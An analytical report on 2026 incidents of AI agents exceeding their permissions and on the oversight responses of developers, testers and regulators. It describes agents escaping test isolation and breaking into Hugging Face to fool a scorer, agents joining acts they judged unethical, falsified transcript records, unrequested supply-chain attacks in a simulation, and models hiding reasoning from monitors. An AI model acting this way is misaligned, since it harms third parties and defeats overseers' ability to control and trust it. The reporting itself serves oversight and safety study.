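Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford also welcomes the decision but wants independent oversight of such decisions. He warns that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem doesn't necessarily fix the cause. His warning matters because OpenAI kept refining the underlying model. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini* reports that OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by early December. When a UK government test showed how good the new model was at hacking, OpenAI said the public version had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests. Safeguards against misuse don't show whether the new model stays within its permissions better than the cancelled one.

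### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The July break-in at Hugging Face shows that a model can do damage outside the company even when no customer has access to it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 known flaws. The main one was an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they exchanged messages and reached the internet through a shared server that supplied their software. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained login details and a limited amount of private data.

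OpenAI let three outside researchers from AI safety organisations study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The internal model was responsible for most of the rest.

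The agents were trying to pass a test. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% came from a group of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check their method. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

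Wijk and colleagues also report that a few agents refused to join the attack, but others recognised it as out of scope and unethical and still joined to help the group. That makes the problem harder to fix, because teaching a model what is forbidden won't do much to prevent actions it already recognises as forbidden.

OpenAI's account includes several dates on which someone might have stopped the agents earlier.

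| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent gets internet access that OpenAI had not allowed |
| Late May | An internal team notices agents' messages and forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brings down the shared server, and OpenAI opens a security investigation |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the server; agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
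| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert leads to a wider investigation |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

About six weeks passed between the first internal sighting and the break-in. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the agents' messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some should have led to an earlier response. Its decisive alert came eight days after the break-in began and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

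The agents in the test also had fewer safeguards than a customer's would have. OpenAI later found that using the public ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. OpenAI had also built monitors that read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works, but was not running them on these tests. The company says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Both estimates come from tests OpenAI itself ran after the event, when its researchers knew what to look for.

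Testers need to remove refusals and misuse classifiers to measure how well a model can hack, but they can still monitor the model and block its access to the internet. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it uses tools in training or testing models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Monitoring has limits too. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some of the recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The changes were small experiments aimed at the scorer and rarely seemed intended to deceive people. Still, a company that relies on such records has to protect them from the models being monitored.

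The three outside researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at one week in July. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its planned fixes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though the researchers say the report mentions every important removal. METR has since called for independent investigations that would trace such behaviour to its causes in training and check whether a developer's fixes would work. The Decoder reports that these investigations could take weeks or months.

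### A pattern across developers and testers

Anthropic also disclosed in late July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A misconfiguration had left an outside test environment connected to the internet. In October, according to Τα Νέα, Anthropic reported further cases in which models exploited software flaws, submitted real web forms or got around limits on data and tools. The company said the effects were limited and involved no customer data or internal systems.

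The UK's AI Security Institute also had an incident on 28 July, when it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took some. The institute urged caution in interpreting the result, which comes from a single challenge. CyberScoop adds that a private security tester reported a similar problem, so carelessness at one company can't explain all of these cases.

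OpenAI had another incident after tightening its controls. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to work offline got past a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring flagged this after 15 minutes and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Detection was far quicker than in July, when 11 days passed between the agents regaining internet access and the alert that exposed them.

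The response to the September alert still took two and a half hours, which is a long time for an agent. In July, more than 50 agents found the new message board within a few hours of the first message. After July, OpenAI told staff to pause an activity if it triggered one of the most severe alerts and they couldn't show within 30 minutes that the alert was false, though the September alert may not have been in that category. In response to the September incident, OpenAI paused all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models.

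### What a simulated attack can show

The UK institute also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, in a simulation that could not affect real systems. The institute switched off the classifiers that would normally block cyberattacks and assigned the model a security test with a limited scope. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, tampering with simulated software that was outside the test's scope and that other people would use. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

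These percentages are consistent with 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each. If those are the actual counts and the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The comparison is better evidence than the 29.2% alone because all the models faced the same simulation.

The headline "despite being told not to" needs some qualification. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. A person might have said no. Astra sometimes treated the reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The clearest violations came after the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, and Astra still occasionally completed attacks.

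The institute considers simulation awareness the main limit on its results. A model that suspects its surroundings are fake may behave better because it expects to be graded, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. The 29.2% therefore can't be used to predict how often Astra would attack real software. The test does show that Astra can carry out the whole attack and sometimes does so unasked. After comparing the transcripts with earlier incidents, the institute concluded that similar behaviour was possible outside a simulation.

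The finding also complicates OpenAI's claim that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions in the company's own tests. Both results could be right if the tests tempted the models in different ways. OpenAI acknowledged in a 9 September correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. It also clarified which tests it had written after training, which is important because a model may do well in situations like those in its training and fail in new ones.

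OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber left its permitted scope in fewer than 1% of test runs. That would be a large improvement on the institute's result for Astra if the tests were comparable, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Even if the true rate were 0.5%, the model would still leave its scope in about 100 of 20,000 runs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, where one agent's message board helped hundreds of others to misbehave. A rate that counts each run separately doesn't measure how misbehaviour spreads between agents.

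### What staff told Axios

On 24 November, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen unnamed sources, that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic feared some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* relays the sources' claim that some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. The sources also said that keeping the systems under control had been difficult or impossible in some tests.

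Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

Readers can't judge how senior these people are or which tests they saw, and worried employees are more likely than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter. Part of their account fits OpenAI's earlier report that Astra could sometimes evade the monitoring of its reasoning, but only when testers instructed it to hide what it was doing. The claim that newer models mislead monitors without being instructed to goes further than both that report and what Wijk and colleagues found in July.

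Neither company disputed the account in the replies these outlets reported. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it.

Anthropic is right about this, and its reply is a strong objection to keeping models internal permanently. Internal-only use has advantages, since a company can watch a few thousand employees more closely than millions of customers and can shut everything down at once. But the July incident showed that OpenAI had watched its own tests less closely than its products. Thieves could also steal an internal model's weights and run it without any safeguards. Business Today reports that one option under consideration is to offer advanced models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications,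 but researchers warn that internal testing and use would still carry risks.

### Anthropic's limits on its own use

Six days after the Axios report, Anthropic announced measures inside the company in addition to the pause in general release. It postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay of at least six weeks is mainly to give the company time to secure its model weights and improve alignment, which is how well a model acts on people's intentions.

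Delaying a model's training addresses unauthorised behaviour earlier than delaying its release, because a model that doesn't exist yet can't escape from a test. The value of the delay depends on how Anthropic uses the time. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. OpenAI's agents escaped in July through broadly similar flaws in OpenAI's own infrastructure.

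The third measure is a trial 14-day wait after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, staff won't use the model for research into making future models more capable, but they may use it for security, alignment and safety work once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which models build better successors without human guidance. Amodei says models can't yet do this but could soon.

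The two-week trial wait gives researchers some time to study a new model before it influences the next one. It disrupts Anthropic's work only slightly, because staff can keep using the previous model in the meantime. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of at least 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities, which is more than four times as long as the trial wait.

Anthropic's wait would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. It starts only when training ends, but OpenAI's agents began exchanging messages during training. It also restricts research rather than testing, and the attack happened during a test. The safety assessments Amodei proposes for new legislation would address the problem more directly. Companies would have to assess a model's alignment, monitoring and security before training it or using it internally, and regulators could block either step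 if they judged the risk unacceptable.
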